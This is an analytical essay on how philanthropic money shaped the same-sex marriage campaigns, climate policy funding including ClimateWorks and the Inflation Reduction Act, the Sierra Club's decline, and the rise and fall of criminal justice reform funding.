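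By October No on 8 had told reporters that its own poll showed it four points behind. It had raised $15.75 million, against at least $25 million on the other side, and its officials blamed the deficit in the poll on having fewer television advertisements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 8 leads in new poll, opponents say*. Donations then surged, and about twenty volunteers from Google, Facebook and Yahoo repaired the campaign's online fundraising. No on 8 finished with $43.3 million to its opponents' $39.9 million, according to The Advocate's *Final Prop. 8 Tally Tops $83 Million* (2009), which means that nearly two-thirds of its money came after it disclosed the poll. Proposition 8 passed by 52 to 48 per cent.

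The best account of the defeat comes from David Fleischer, an organiser who spent more than a year studying the campaign's unpublished polls and documents. The other side's most-shown advertisement, aimed at parents, had a little girl tell her mother she had learned in school that she could marry a princess. In *Behind the numbers of Prop. 8* (Los Angeles Times, 2010), Fleischer estimated that 687,000 voters moved towards the ban in the last six weeks, more than 500,000 of them parents with children at home. The measure passed by about 600,000 votes. Many people had blamed Black voters, most of whom did support the ban, but Fleischer found that their views had hardly changed during the campaign.

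No on 8 took about two weeks to answer the advertisement. The blogger Jim Burroway (2010) summarised Fleischer's other criticisms in *Prop 8 Report*. The campaign replaced its leaders a month before the vote, and its advertising changed with them. It had 51,000 volunteers but used them mainly to list supporters who were already likely to vote. Most of its advertisements avoided the word "gay" because vaguer appeals did better in polls, but only the two that used it measurably moved voters.

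Even the 52–48 result overstated support for the losing side, because some people voted "no" thinking it was a vote against same-sex marriage. David Caldwell, who worked on the report, explained under Burroway's post that an estimated 875,000 people voted "no" by mistake and 650,000 voted "yes" by mistake. Correcting both errors widens the gap by 450,000 votes, to roughly a million. Several readers doubted that anyone could know this, but the campaign's pollsters had asked people both how they would vote and what they meant their vote to do.

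The officials who blamed a shortage of advertisements had a point, because the other side had much more money when the attack began. Fleischer counts the late fundraising as one of the campaign's two best moves, along with the advertisement that finally answered the attack about children. But $15.75 million was more than enough to make and air one reply. The late surge paid for a lot of airtime, although the campaign had not decided what to say. A year later, Maine's voters repealed their state's same-sex marriage law after a similar attack, and Burroway thinks the campaign there answered it just as weakly.

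### What the research changed

A study that the Gill Foundation paid for in the mid-2000s found that 57 per cent of people thought gay Americans did not share their basic values. From 2006 the Collaborative and its members funded long interviews and trial advertisements in California. In one test, an advertisement meant to create empathy with gay couples ran for a week in one county. Support rose eleven points there and stayed flat in a comparison county. The first county was later the only one in Southern California to reject Proposition 8. This was a single test, and the county may have been friendlier to begin with, but the No on 8 campaign seems to have made little use of the result.

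After 2009, Freedom to Marry hired Thalia Zepatos, an experienced campaigner, who went through more than 85 sets of data from earlier state campaigns with the pollster Lisa Grove. According to *Hearts and Minds* (Foreman, 2016), the central finding was that straight people said they had married for love and commitment but thought gay people wanted to marry for rights and benefits. The movement had been leading with rights and benefits, so its advertising reinforced the idea that gay couples wanted something different from marriage. Ordinary polls had missed this and had pointed to the rights argument. Starting the research cost about ten times as much as a statewide poll in California, and Foreman, who worked for the Haas Fund, says the money was very hard to find.

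The new advertisements were about love and commitment, and often featured long-married parents and grandparents of gay people. According to HuffPost's *The Marriage Movement's Secret Weapon*, the groups gave state campaigns their drafts, transcripts and detailed polling so that each campaign could adapt the message to local people.

In November 2012, same-sex marriage was on the ballot in Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington, and the movement won all four votes after losing in more than thirty states. Its campaigns raised nearly $42 million, compared with their opponents' $11 million, and much of the money came early enough to book airtime before prices rose. California's No on 8 campaign had lost in 2008 despite raising slightly more than its opponents, so the timing and the message probably mattered more than the total, though an advantage of almost four to one must have helped.

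### How much of the victory the money explains

Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. The main case study, *Hearts & Minds* (2015), is by the Proteus Fund, which housed the Collaborative. Candid interviewed the Collaborative's director, Foreman was a member of the Collaborative, and Bridgespan relied on interviews with Foreman and Wolfson. Soskis is the most independent source, although he was writing for another grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, and worked from published accounts.

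Even the Collaborative's own evaluation of the 2012 campaigns is cautious about their effect. Its strongest case is Maine, where support rose from 47 per cent in November 2009 to 53 per cent in June 2011, a period when only charitable money was being spent, and stayed there until the vote. But national support was rising too, with a poll in August 2010 finding a majority for the first time, and the evaluation had no similar state without a campaign for comparison. In Washington, it credited the media work with one to three points, in a contest that the movement won by more than seven.

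Maryland's campaign is an awkward case for the funders' method because it won without meeting Freedom to Marry's benchmarks. The organisation therefore gave it advice but no money, but the Human Rights Campaign, the largest gay-rights group, funded it. The governor lent the campaign his pollsters and fundraisers, and support among Black voters jumped after President Obama endorsed same-sex marriage in May 2012.

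Generational change explains part of the national shift, but polling for the campaigns suggested that at least half of it came from people changing their minds. The reason they gave most often was getting to know a gay person. Gill, who spent more on the cause than anyone, called the growing number of people coming out to friends and family the most important force "by far". Campaigns arranged for voters and legislators to meet gay couples, but most conversations between gay people and those they knew happened without any funder's help.

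Litigants also went ahead of the plan. In 2009 Chad Griffin, a political consultant, organised a federal lawsuit against Proposition 8. Nine gay-rights groups publicly opposed going to federal court so soon, and Gill attacked the idea at his own donors' conference. Griffin instead raised an initial $3–5 million from the film producer Rob Reiner and his friends in Hollywood. Edie Windsor sought to challenge the Defense of Marriage Act after receiving a huge tax bill on her late wife's estate. Leading groups told her it was the wrong time, but she found a lawyer who took the case for free.

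In June 2013 the Supreme Court decided both cases. It restored same-sex marriage in California on a technical ground and, by five votes to four, struck down the core of the Act. Within months couples were suing across the country, including in states where the funders had done little. By the time the Court heard *Obergefell*, 37 states had same-sex marriage, compared with the ten in the plan.

The plan didn't predict how the campaign would end, and two of the lawsuits that ended the campaign began against the wishes of the people who wrote the plan. The movement was lucky that its main funders couldn't stop other donors, whereas climate funders in the same years had placed most of their hopes on a single strategy. Still, the state victories helped the lawyers. Justice Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinions in the Defense of Marriage Act case and in *Obergefell*, pointed to the states that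 had changed their laws in the first and to the long public debate in the second.

Soskis thinks the campaign probably would not have won so much so quickly without the money, and leaves open whether it would have won eventually. That seems right, and the speed may have mattered more than one might expect, because *Obergefell* was a 5–4 decision and Kennedy retired in 2018. A case that arrived five years later would have met a more conservative court.

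### What marriage may have displaced

Many gay and lesbian activists never wanted marriage to be the goal. Some thought marriage was a patriarchal institution to be avoided. Others thought the fight for it was unwinnable, and expected that trying would lose them workplace protections that were within reach. A later complaint was about who had chosen the goal. In 2015, a researcher at the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, which monitors foundations, wrote that the movement's leaders had mostly been its least marginalised members: white, well-educated men who were not transgender.

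Wolfson replied that campaigning for marriage, by talking about love and commitment, would change how Americans saw gay people and make other legal protections easier to win. Supporters can also point out that marriage and civil unions received only 9.8 per cent of foundation money for LGBTQ causes between 1970 and 2010. Some donors, perhaps including Singer, might have given little to other parts of the movement.

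The share is fair evidence against the charge that marriage took most of the money. It is weaker evidence about leaders' time and political favours, which no one counted, and it doesn't cover Freedom to Marry's biggest years. The claim that marriage would open the way to other gains has held up in part. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law protects people from being fired for being gay or transgender, but Congress has never passed a general ban on discrimination against them in housing or public services. Transgender people, whom the marriage advertisements hardly mentioned, have gained least.

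### After the ruling

The Collaborative's members had agreed from the start to close it once the Supreme Court ruled their way, according to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Civil Marriage Collaborative* (2018). By June 2016, both the Collaborative and Freedom to Marry were shutting down. Staff and grantees can see a planned ending coming, which reduces the risk of a sudden loss of funding, and nobody has to invent a new mission to keep the organisation going.

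Groups with a broader purpose had a harder time knowing what to do next. *Donors to Gay Causes Consider Their Next Steps* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, November 2014) described a new Arcus Foundation effort that opened with the question "Is there a future for the LGBTQ movement?" New York's main state group, the Empire State Pride Agenda, announced in December 2015 that it would disband because it had achieved its chief aims. The Collaborative had given the Pride Agenda's charitable arm nearly $1.3 million.

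A bequest from Ric Weiland, an early Microsoft employee, helped some of the national groups avoid this kind of ending. His estate gave nearly $68 million to the Pride Foundation in 2008, and 70 per cent of it went to ten leading organisations in instalments over several years. Activists credited it with getting them through the recession with few job losses. The money was for gay rights in general, so its purpose did not end when same-sex marriage was won.

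Opponents turned to transgender issues almost at once. In November 2015 Houston's voters repealed an anti-discrimination ordinance after advertisements suggested that it would let men follow girls into toilets. North Carolina restricted transgender people's use of public toilets the following March, and by 2025 more than half the states had banned some medical treatment for transgender minors. Terry Schilling, who runs the conservative American Principles Project, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that activists had been looking for a new issue after losing on marriage.

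That makes the marriage victory one cause of the new campaign, but not the money or the closures. The warning about danger to children was much older than either. Burroway traces it to Anita Bryant's 1977 campaign against gay rights in Florida. If Freedom to Marry had stayed open, its experienced staff and donor list might have helped, but it had no tested message about gender identity, and its existing message relied on how familiar marriage was.

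Same-sex marriage itself has held up. In 2022 Congress replaced the Defense of Marriage Act, with some Republican votes, with the Respect for Marriage Act, an amended version of a bill that Freedom to Marry says it helped to draft. In May 2025 Gallup found that 68 per cent of Americans supported same-sex marriage, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 76 per cent of independents. Republican support was 41 per cent, down from 55 per cent in 2021 and 2022. The fall came years after the funders had left. It also came at the height of the fight over transgender rights, which may have made some Republicans less supportive of gay rights generally. But Republicans were also moving right on other subjects, and a poll can't separate the two causes.

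## Climate philanthropy from cap and trade to 2026

In 2007, six American foundations paid consultants to work out how philanthropy could do the most about global warming. California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007) set out the resulting plan, which aimed to cut the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions by 30 billion tons by 2030 and drew on advice from more than 150 scientists, policy analysts, conservationists and officials. The consultants estimated that funders were giving about $200 million a year to climate work, called for another $600 million a year, and made a legal cap on carbon emissions one of their top priorities.

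The next year the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations pledged more than $1 billion over five years and set up the ClimateWorks Foundation to spend it. The pledge roughly doubled the money going to the cause. Hewlett's share was $500 million, the largest grant it had ever made, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. The consulting firm McKinsey received nearly $45 million of the money, mostly for a strategy that divided the problem into a grid of six regions and five economic sectors and estimated how much carbon could be saved in each square. Staff called the grid the "Sudoku", according to *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy.

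ClimateWorks bet heavily on a treaty at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference and on a cap-and-trade law in the United States, under which the government would limit total emissions and companies would trade permits to emit within the limit. The conference ended without a binding agreement. In 2007 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and other green groups had joined large companies such as Duke Energy in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to negotiate a cap-and-trade bill both sides could support. The House of Representatives passed a version in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. In the Senate the bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

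### Skocpol's diagnosis

The most discussed explanation came from Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard. Her *Naming the Problem* (2013) compared the climate campaign with the campaign for health reform, which succeeded in March 2010 under the same president and Congress. The climate campaign had hundreds of millions of dollars from foundations and rich donors to prepare with, whereas Health Care for America Now (HCAN), the coalition that Skocpol thinks made the difference on health, had about $47 million over two years. More than half of that came from one foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies.

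HCAN was a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups. It started organising in early 2008, before the presidential election, and planned for all fifty states rather than just the competitive ones. Its members agreed on detailed aims, and the larger ones each had to commit two staff members and $500,000 in resources. When Congress would not accept its favourite proposal, a public insurance plan, HCAN dropped the demand and kept its local groups pressing nervous Democrats to vote for the rest.

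The climate funders divided the work differently. USCAP's members negotiated the bill's text, while separate organisations tried to build general public support for it without expecting ordinary supporters to care how it would work. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80–100 million a year. Clean Energy Works, launched just after the House vote, sent about 200 organisers to 28 states and spent some $50 million on advertising with the slogan "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security."

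Skocpol also thinks USCAP's bargain was lopsided. A company could join and still belong to a trade association that was lobbying against the bill, while EDF and NRDC had to defend every concession they had made. Groups further to the left had never agreed to the bargain, and they opposed the Senate drafts more strongly after the BP oil spill in the spring of 2010.

In Skocpol's account, the climate groups had no trouble spending the money on the experts and advertisements they wanted, but those were the wrong things to buy. She accepts that industry and conservative opponents spent far more, but thinks the reformers had enough to build something like HCAN if they had wanted to.

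The comparison between health reform and the climate bill is imperfect, though. Democrats finished health reform by using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Skocpol (2013) acknowledges in *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that the climate bill could not use it, because more than two dozen Democratic senators voted in April 2009 to rule it out. Many of them came from states that depended on coal, oil or coal-fired electricity. Skocpol would say that organising in those states could have changed their minds, and maybe it would have, but health reform never faced a regional interest of that kind. Her evidence about HCAN's influence is also indirect, and the Washington insiders she interviewed mostly dismissed that influence.

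### How green groups and funders replied

Eric Pooley, who had written a book about the climate campaign and then joined EDF, answered Skocpol in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He argued that the problem was execution rather than strategy. USCAP was the part of the campaign that worked, he wrote, because it ended business's effective veto over climate legislation and did more than anything else to get the bill through the House. Its founders had always meant it to be one part of a wider coalition, but the rest of the coalition did too little. He added that the groups had only a brief opening after the 2008 election and no time to build a mass movement, that the president chose to put health care first, and that the oil industry joined the fight in earnest in the summer of 2009.

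Pooley himself says that many environmental groups with strong local networks stayed out of the campaign because the substance of the bill didn't excite them. This seems to help Skocpol's case, since their lack of enthusiasm resulted from the bargain with industry and is hard to blame on bad execution.

Funders were readier to accept criticism. In *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2018), Justin Guay, a climate programme officer at Packard, said funders had been "too technocratic, too top down, and, quite frankly, politically naïve". Lee Wasserman, whose Rockefeller Family Fund had paid for research into the defeat, said the big green groups had grown up when both parties supported clean air and water, and were good at designing policy but had never built a political movement. Luers (2013), who worked at the Skoll Global Threats Fund,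 partly blamed philanthropy's preference for policy and technical work. Luers relied on Skocpol and on *The Too Polite Revolution*, a companion study by the journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013), so this is better evidence that funders had accepted the diagnosis than that it was right.

The funders disagreed on a remedy. The investor Tom Steyer and a network of progressive donors called the Democracy Alliance wanted to beat Republicans by organising on the left, especially in poor and non-white communities. Hewlett and the MacArthur Foundation paid for work with conservatives, because Congress had never passed a major environmental law without votes from both parties. Marc Gunther, who wrote the Chronicle article, thought the two groups of funders were working against each other. Skocpol had also noticed that the many reports on the defeat tended to recommend more funding for groups like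 their writers' own.

Hewlett and Packard also commissioned a frank case study of ClimateWorks. Its lead writer, Gayle Peterson, called the foundation "a billion-dollar bet that went bust." The organisation had no clear structure, didn't listen well, and failed to persuade other funders to follow its plan. Outsiders saw the study only because hackers leaked the emails of John Podesta, a ClimateWorks board member. From 2012, under a new chief executive, ClimateWorks became a place for climate funders to meet and kept track of who was paying for what. By 2020 it was spending less than $100 million a year.

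### Six billion dollars a year

Nearly every figure on what happened next comes from those records. The first five figures below are from *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), and the last is from *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026). These figures cover foundations' giving for cutting emissions worldwide and leave out most work on adapting to a warmer climate.

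| Year | Foundation giving, $ billion | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.7 | |
| 2020 | 2.3 | 35% |
| 2021 | 3.4 | 48% |
| 2022 | 4.2 | 24% |
| 2023 | 4.8 | 14% |
| 2024 | about 6 | about 25% |

The growth column is rough because ClimateWorks revises its figures with each edition. An earlier edition put the 2020 total at "at least $1.9 billion", according to Devex's *Climate change philanthropy is rising but not quickly enough*, and the later figure is a fifth higher. Menon and Dooley describe the 2024 total as 30 per cent up on 2023, which implies that ClimateWorks has since lowered its 2023 figure to about $4.6 billion, unless rounding explains the gap. Adding gifts from individuals takes the 2024 total to between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), a range too wide to be much use for spotting a trend.

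Still, no plausible revision of the figures would remove the surge. Foundation giving grew by almost 30 per cent a year for five years, partly because of new donors such as Jeff Bezos's fund, started in 2020. That is very fast by ordinary standards, though the field as a whole grew more slowly than Freedom to Marry did as a single organisation. The series is also closer to what groups could spend than donors' announcements are, because ClimateWorks tries to count a pledge of $50 million over ten years as $5 million a year.

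Of the $16.4 billion that Esmaeili and colleagues traced between 2019 and 2023, $5.2 billion went to work in the United States, about $2 billion to work in Europe and $4.8 billion to global work. Giving to Africa, to Latin America and to the smaller countries of Asia and Oceania each rose by 160 per cent or more, but it started so low that together they still received only about a fifth of the money aimed at a single country or region. The imbalance grew in 2024, when the United States and Europe received more than 70 per cent. Some of the money intended for poorer countries also goes to organisations in rich ones. Groups based in the United States and Europe received at least 75 per cent of the 2019 to 2023 total, though only about 45 per cent was for work there.

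Surabi Menon, a vice-president at ClimateWorks, gives several reasons. Foundations know too little about unfamiliar countries to vet groups there, some boards restrict where money can go, compliance across borders is expensive, and funders see few established groups to support. She also lists "concerns about absorptive capacity."

Funders are partly responsible for that concern. Only about 14 per cent of foundation money in poorer and middle-income countries came as general operating support, compared with nearly a third in the United States and Europe. A group that receives only project grants will struggle to hire a finance director before a large grant arrives, and the funder can then cite that gap as a weakness. Esmaeili and colleagues make a similar point about Brazil, where giving rose only from $70 million to $95 million in four years. They expected further increases and warned that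 groups there would need help to absorb the money. Africa may provide a better test, because foundation money for food and farming there rose from $30 million to nearly $80 million in a single year, 2024. It will take some time to see how well the recipients coped.

Between 2019 and 2023, the funders' largest category in the United States was public engagement, at about $205 million a year, compared with $135 million for clean electricity. These figures do not show whether the funders took Skocpol's advice, because ClimateWorks counts advertising and grassroots organising together, and the difference between them was central to her argument.

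### What the money can claim in the Inflation Reduction Act

In August 2022 President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history. Senate Democrats valued its climate and energy measures at $369 billion. The law mostly gave tax credits to companies that built wind farms, solar plants or battery factories, and to households that bought electric cars or heat pumps. It did not cap emissions. In 2013 Skocpol had doubted that such subsidies could replace a price on carbon, but they were much easier to pass.

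Climate funders can reasonably claim some credit for the groundwork behind the Inflation Reduction Act. Hal Harvey, ClimateWorks' first chief executive, went on to lead Energy Innovation, a research firm whose estimates of the bill's effect on emissions were widely quoted during the debate. Rewiring America, a nonprofit founded in 2020, had made the case for helping households switch from gas and petrol to electricity. Young activists in the Sunrise Movement pushed the Democratic presidential candidates towards bigger climate plans. Bill Gates, by his own account, lobbied Joe Manchin, the West Virginia senator whose vote decided whether the bill passed.

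But the bill depended heavily on things that foundations had little to do with. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with the vice-president's casting vote, and that was possible only because Democrats had won both of Georgia's seats in run-off elections in January 2021. Manchin broke off talks in mid-July 2022 and returned two weeks later with a deal he had negotiated privately with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. This was the kind of insider bargain that Skocpol had criticised. It succeeded because Democrats were now willing to use reconciliation for climate, which they had refused to do in 2009.

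Advocates have their strongest claim to credit for that change of heart, since somebody had persuaded the party to treat climate as a priority. But falling prices for solar panels and batteries had also made the policy cheaper, and the party had fewer senators from coal states left to object. My guess is that philanthropy did more to shape the law than to get it passed. It may still have been worth the money. Foundation funding for American climate work over five years came to about 1.4 per cent of the law's $369 billion, so even a small increase in the odds of passage would have paid for it, provided that the law lasted.

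### Why the law came apart

Much of it lasted less than three years. In July 2025 a Republican Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ended the credits for electric cars that September and the credits for home improvements such as heat pumps at the end of the year. Developers of wind and solar farms had to start building within a year or finish by the end of 2027 to keep their credits. The credits for batteries, nuclear and geothermal power, and carbon capture mostly survived, with new restrictions.

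The main reason is that Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress and wanted savings to help pay for tax cuts. A law that one party passes by a single vote can be repealed by the same procedure, and the new Act also passed the Senate 51 to 50.

Many supporters of the 2022 law had expected its benefits to protect it. Most of the new factories were going to Republican districts, and in March 2025 twenty-one House Republicans signed a letter in defence of the credits. Nearly all of them then voted for the bill. Household benefits did little to protect the law either, as about 3.4 million households, a few per cent of all taxpayers, claimed the credits for home energy improvements in 2023.

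In 2013 Skocpol recommended a more visible policy, a carbon tax with 75–80 per cent of the revenue returned to citizens as an annual cheque, so that voters would notice what they stood to lose. Canada tried something similar. Households received regular carbon rebates, but opponents still made the tax deeply unpopular, and in 2025 a government that supported climate action dropped the consumer charge.

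What survived fits the strategy of the funders who had courted the centre and the right. Hewlett and Packard had long supported the Clean Air Task Force, a leading advocate of capturing carbon from fossil fuel plants. But oil companies and electric utilities also wanted the carbon capture credits, which is probably a better explanation for why the credits survived.

### The Sierra Club

Of all American environmental groups, the Sierra Club came closest to having what Skocpol wanted. John Muir founded it in 1892, and it has elected volunteer leaders and chapters in every state as well as hundreds of paid staff. The club did very well in Donald Trump's first term. Supporters give more when they feel that a cause they had taken for granted is under threat, and in 2019, helped by a capital campaign, the club had its best year ever for donations.

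The Sierra Club raised its staff's pay in the late 2010s. In July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it publicly condemned racist remarks in the writings of its founder, John Muir. It also put more work into racial and economic justice and into its own workplace culture.

By 2025 the Sierra Club had lost 60 per cent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, according to Fahrenthold and Brown's (2025) New York Times article, *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*. It had held three rounds of layoffs since 2022 and had been facing a projected deficit of $40 million. Of the 330 union members who voted in 2024 on a no-confidence motion against the executive director, Ben Jealous, more than 90 per cent supported it, according to Inside Climate News' *Layoffs, Votes of No Confidence and a Leader on Leave*. Two former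 board members defended Jealous, saying he was the target of a racist campaign. The board dismissed him in the summer of 2025.

The Times told this as a story of mission drift, from protecting the environment to social justice. Loren Blackford, the new executive director, rejected most of it. Blackford (2025), in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, made three factual objections:

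- **Income.** Accounting rules make the club record a multi-year gift in the year it arrives, so 2019 looked unusually rich and the years when it spent the money looked poor. The club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017.
- **Members.** The club had changed how it counts supporters, and it now has 3.38 million, including its active email lists.
- **Politics.** It spent $1.5 million in the 2024 election cycle, when the Times had found no federal donations.

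She is right that the accounting makes the fall from 2019 look worse than it was. The comparison with 2017 is less reassuring than it sounds, because prices rose by about 28 per cent between 2017 and 2024. An extra $20 million beats inflation only if the club raised less than about $71 million in 2017, and it probably raised more. The membership figures measure different things. A 60 per cent fall from four million would leave 1.6 million, less than half of what Blackford claims, and the club's power never came from people who were only names on an email list. Neither side's count shows when people left or why.

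David Karpf, who studies social movements, offers another explanation. He rejoined the club's board in 2024 because he thought the club was in difficulty, so he is not simply loyal to its management. In *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement* (Karpf, 2025), he points out that supporters don't rush to help a second time, because the second loss is less of a shock. He attributes more than half of the club's internal breakdown to the pandemic. A volunteer-run organisation depends on trust that people build by meeting, and after 2020 the meetings moved online and, for lack of money, mostly stayed there.

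Karpf also doubts that widening the mission was a mistake in itself. In the 1960s a board member complained that worrying about pesticides was making the club lose focus, a view few environmentalists would share now.

If the wider mission had driven supporters away, narrower environmental groups would probably have done noticeably better in the same years. The evidence is thin, but it leans towards Karpf's view. McDonnell (2026), in *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump — and fix itself*, reported that many environmental groups had money problems in 2025 as small donations dried up. But McDonnell thought the club had caused some of its own troubles by spending so much effort on its members' choice of words and on disputes over subjects such as the Middle East.

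The cuts don't fit the drift story very well, because the layoffs continued after the club had dropped much of the wider work. According to the Progressive Workers Union's *Nation’s oldest environmental nonprofit plans third consecutive year of layoffs* (2025), management had already eliminated the club's equity team and its environmental justice campaigns. The union expected to lose about 140 jobs in two and a half years, and complained that the club was spending more than $20 million on consultants, executive salaries and other executive costs.

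A more ordinary cause, a funding cliff, explains most of this. The club took on higher costs in its best years and paid for some of its work with temporary gifts and grants. It ran deficits in 2023 and 2024, and in July 2025 its leaders told staff that some national campaigns would close because their grants had run out. The arguments over equity probably made the cliff harder to manage by using up leaders' time and volunteers' goodwill, but the club would likely have had to shrink without them. Blackford said in February 2026 that membership was growing again and that the club would keep its commitment to social justice. If the growth lasts, it will be some further evidence against the Times's version.

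### Rewiring America

Rewiring America, which worked only on getting American homes off fossil fuels, had no comparable quarrel about its purpose. The 2022 law created a Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, and in April 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) awarded $2 billion of it to Power Forward Communities, a coalition that Rewiring America had formed with established charities including Habitat for Humanity and United Way. The coalition was to help pay for efficient electric equipment in homes, especially for poorer families, and Rewiring America grew to do its part.

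In February 2025 the new head of the EPA, Lee Zeldin, attacked the fund as a scheme to hand public money to political allies, and the government froze the accounts. The EPA cancelled the grants in March. Stacey Abrams, twice the Democratic candidate for governor of Georgia, had been a lawyer for Rewiring America, and President Trump used her name to ridicule the award in a speech to Congress. Also in March, Rewiring America laid off 36 people, 28 per cent of its staff, and blamed the freeze. The groups sued, and federal courts ruled both for and against them.

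The award was a signed agreement, and the money was already in accounts at a commercial bank, which is about as safe as a government grant gets. The hiring was therefore less rash than it looks in hindsight. Waiting for the 2024 election before hiring permanent staff might have been wiser, but it would also have delayed work that Congress had told the EPA to fund quickly.

Donors could have covered the salaries of 36 people, but they could not have replaced the programme. The $2 billion was equal to a third of what all the world's foundations gave to cutting emissions in 2024, and the EPA cancelled about $20 billion of these grants in total. This loss of funding therefore had little to do with philanthropy, except that foundations had spent years helping groups win federal money and, with hindsight, less time helping them prepare to lose it.

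### Breakthrough Energy

Bill Gates founded Breakthrough Energy in 2015 to speed up clean technology through investment and policy work. In March 2025 it laid off dozens of people, closing its US policy team and its European unit and letting go most of the staff who worked with other climate organisations. Its investment arm continued to operate.

Bill Gates, the founder of Breakthrough Energy, had decided to spend the money differently. He was still one of the richest people in the world, and the organization had not drifted from its mission or lost a grant. With Republicans in control in Washington, a climate policy team had less to win, which probably influenced him. He made a broader argument in an essay that October, urging governments and donors to judge climate spending by how much it improves people's lives and to worry less about temperature targets.

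Even if Gates was right about all of that, his decision made things harder for others. The team disappeared four months before Congress voted on the tax credits it had helped to win. A few dozen people probably couldn't have saved the credits, given the party-line vote, but they might have got better terms for one technology or another. Organisations that had relied on Breakthrough Energy for grants or expertise also had to look for replacements in the worst year for American climate policy in a long time. The group had belonged to Gates from the start, so this was not a case of donor capture. When one donor supplies nearly all of an organisation's money, the donor's change of mind can do as much damage as a scandal or a lost election does elsewhere.

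### Layoffs while the total held up

ClimateWorks thinks that total climate giving did not fall in 2025, despite the layoffs. Menon and Dooley report early signs that it held steady or kept rising, and ClimateWorks' chief executive, Helen Mountford, says the same in the Packard Foundation's *In conversation*. Both statements rest on the same early survey and interviews, so they count as one piece of evidence. The 2025 figure could also change by several hundred million dollars when the full data come in, as earlier figures have.

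Even if the ClimateWorks estimate holds, it does not contradict the layoffs. ClimateWorks counts foundations' gifts worldwide, while the layoffs were in the United States and resulted largely from losses of other income. Its foundation series excludes small donors and federal agencies. The Sierra Club's projected deficit of $40 million was less than 1 per cent of what foundations gave in 2024, and funding for a field can grow by a billion dollars in a year without any of it reaching the groups that are laying people off.

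Money that does reach them may come from very few people. Michael Bloomberg was the main backer of the Sierra Club's campaign to close coal-fired power plants, which Blackford still describes as a top priority. He has given more than $3 billion to climate causes over the past decade and has so far kept giving.

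## Criminal justice reform and the reaction against it

In 2014 the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's grantmaker, gave the ACLU $50 million to campaign against mass incarceration. American prisons and jails then held about 2.2 million adults, and the ACLU aimed to halve that number by 2020. Many other large donors followed, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Work in Progress* (2020). They helped change laws, prosecutors and how both parties talked about crime, but the number of people behind bars fell only slightly. In 2020 the Sentencing Project, a research group, calculated that at the current rate, halving the number would take until 2091.

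### A steep rise and a disputed fall

Foundations had worked on prisons and drug laws for decades. Open Society's first American project, in 1994, was a group opposing the criminalisation of drugs, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why Criminal Justice?* (2020). The field had also already had one sudden loss of funding, when the JEHT Foundation, an important early funder, closed in early 2009 because its donors had lost their money in Bernard Madoff's fraud.

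The surge came after the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, over a police killing. *Funding for Criminal Justice Reform* (Wolfe, 2024) gives yearly totals that Bridgespan compiled from Candid's grants database.

| Year | Commitments to criminal justice reform, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 110.6 |
| 2015 | 116.1 |
| 2016 | 153.1 |
| 2017 | 215.2 |
| 2018 | 250.0 |
| 2019 | 388 |
| 2020 | 682.2 |
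| 2021 | 341.2 |
| 2022 (incomplete) | 376.6 |

Funding did rise, but the spike and the fall partly reflect how grants are counted. Bridgespan ran the same search three months earlier and got different totals for every year, with the peak in 2019. Candid counts a commitment when a funder makes it, so a few large pledges can distort the whole trend. Ford told Wolfe that it committed $12.9 million in 2019, not counting a separate $100 million fund for former prisoners' job prospects. It committed $117.1 million in 2020, as part of a $1 billion bond issue for racial justice, and $22.3 million in 2021. Candid's 2021 total also can't include all of the $350 million that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative pledged that January, because the total is smaller than the pledge. Still, every leader Wolfe consulted agreed that funding had dropped.

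The MacArthur Foundation was the largest early funder, giving a quarter of the money between 2014 and 2018, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Its Safety and Justice Challenge, which paid cities and counties to reduce their jail populations, began in 2015 as a $75 million programme, and the foundation eventually awarded $381.5 million. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, made hundreds of grants totalling more than $130 million over six years. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which belongs to Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, had committed $164 million by January 2021. Arnold Ventures, founded by the former energy trader John Arnold and his wife Laura, gave $47.6 million in 2019 alone.

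Several of these donors used limited-liability companies, which can fund lobbying and ballot campaigns as well as charity. They could therefore back a law from the first research paper to the final vote, whereas the foundations that supported same-sex marriage had to leave the political work to separate donors.

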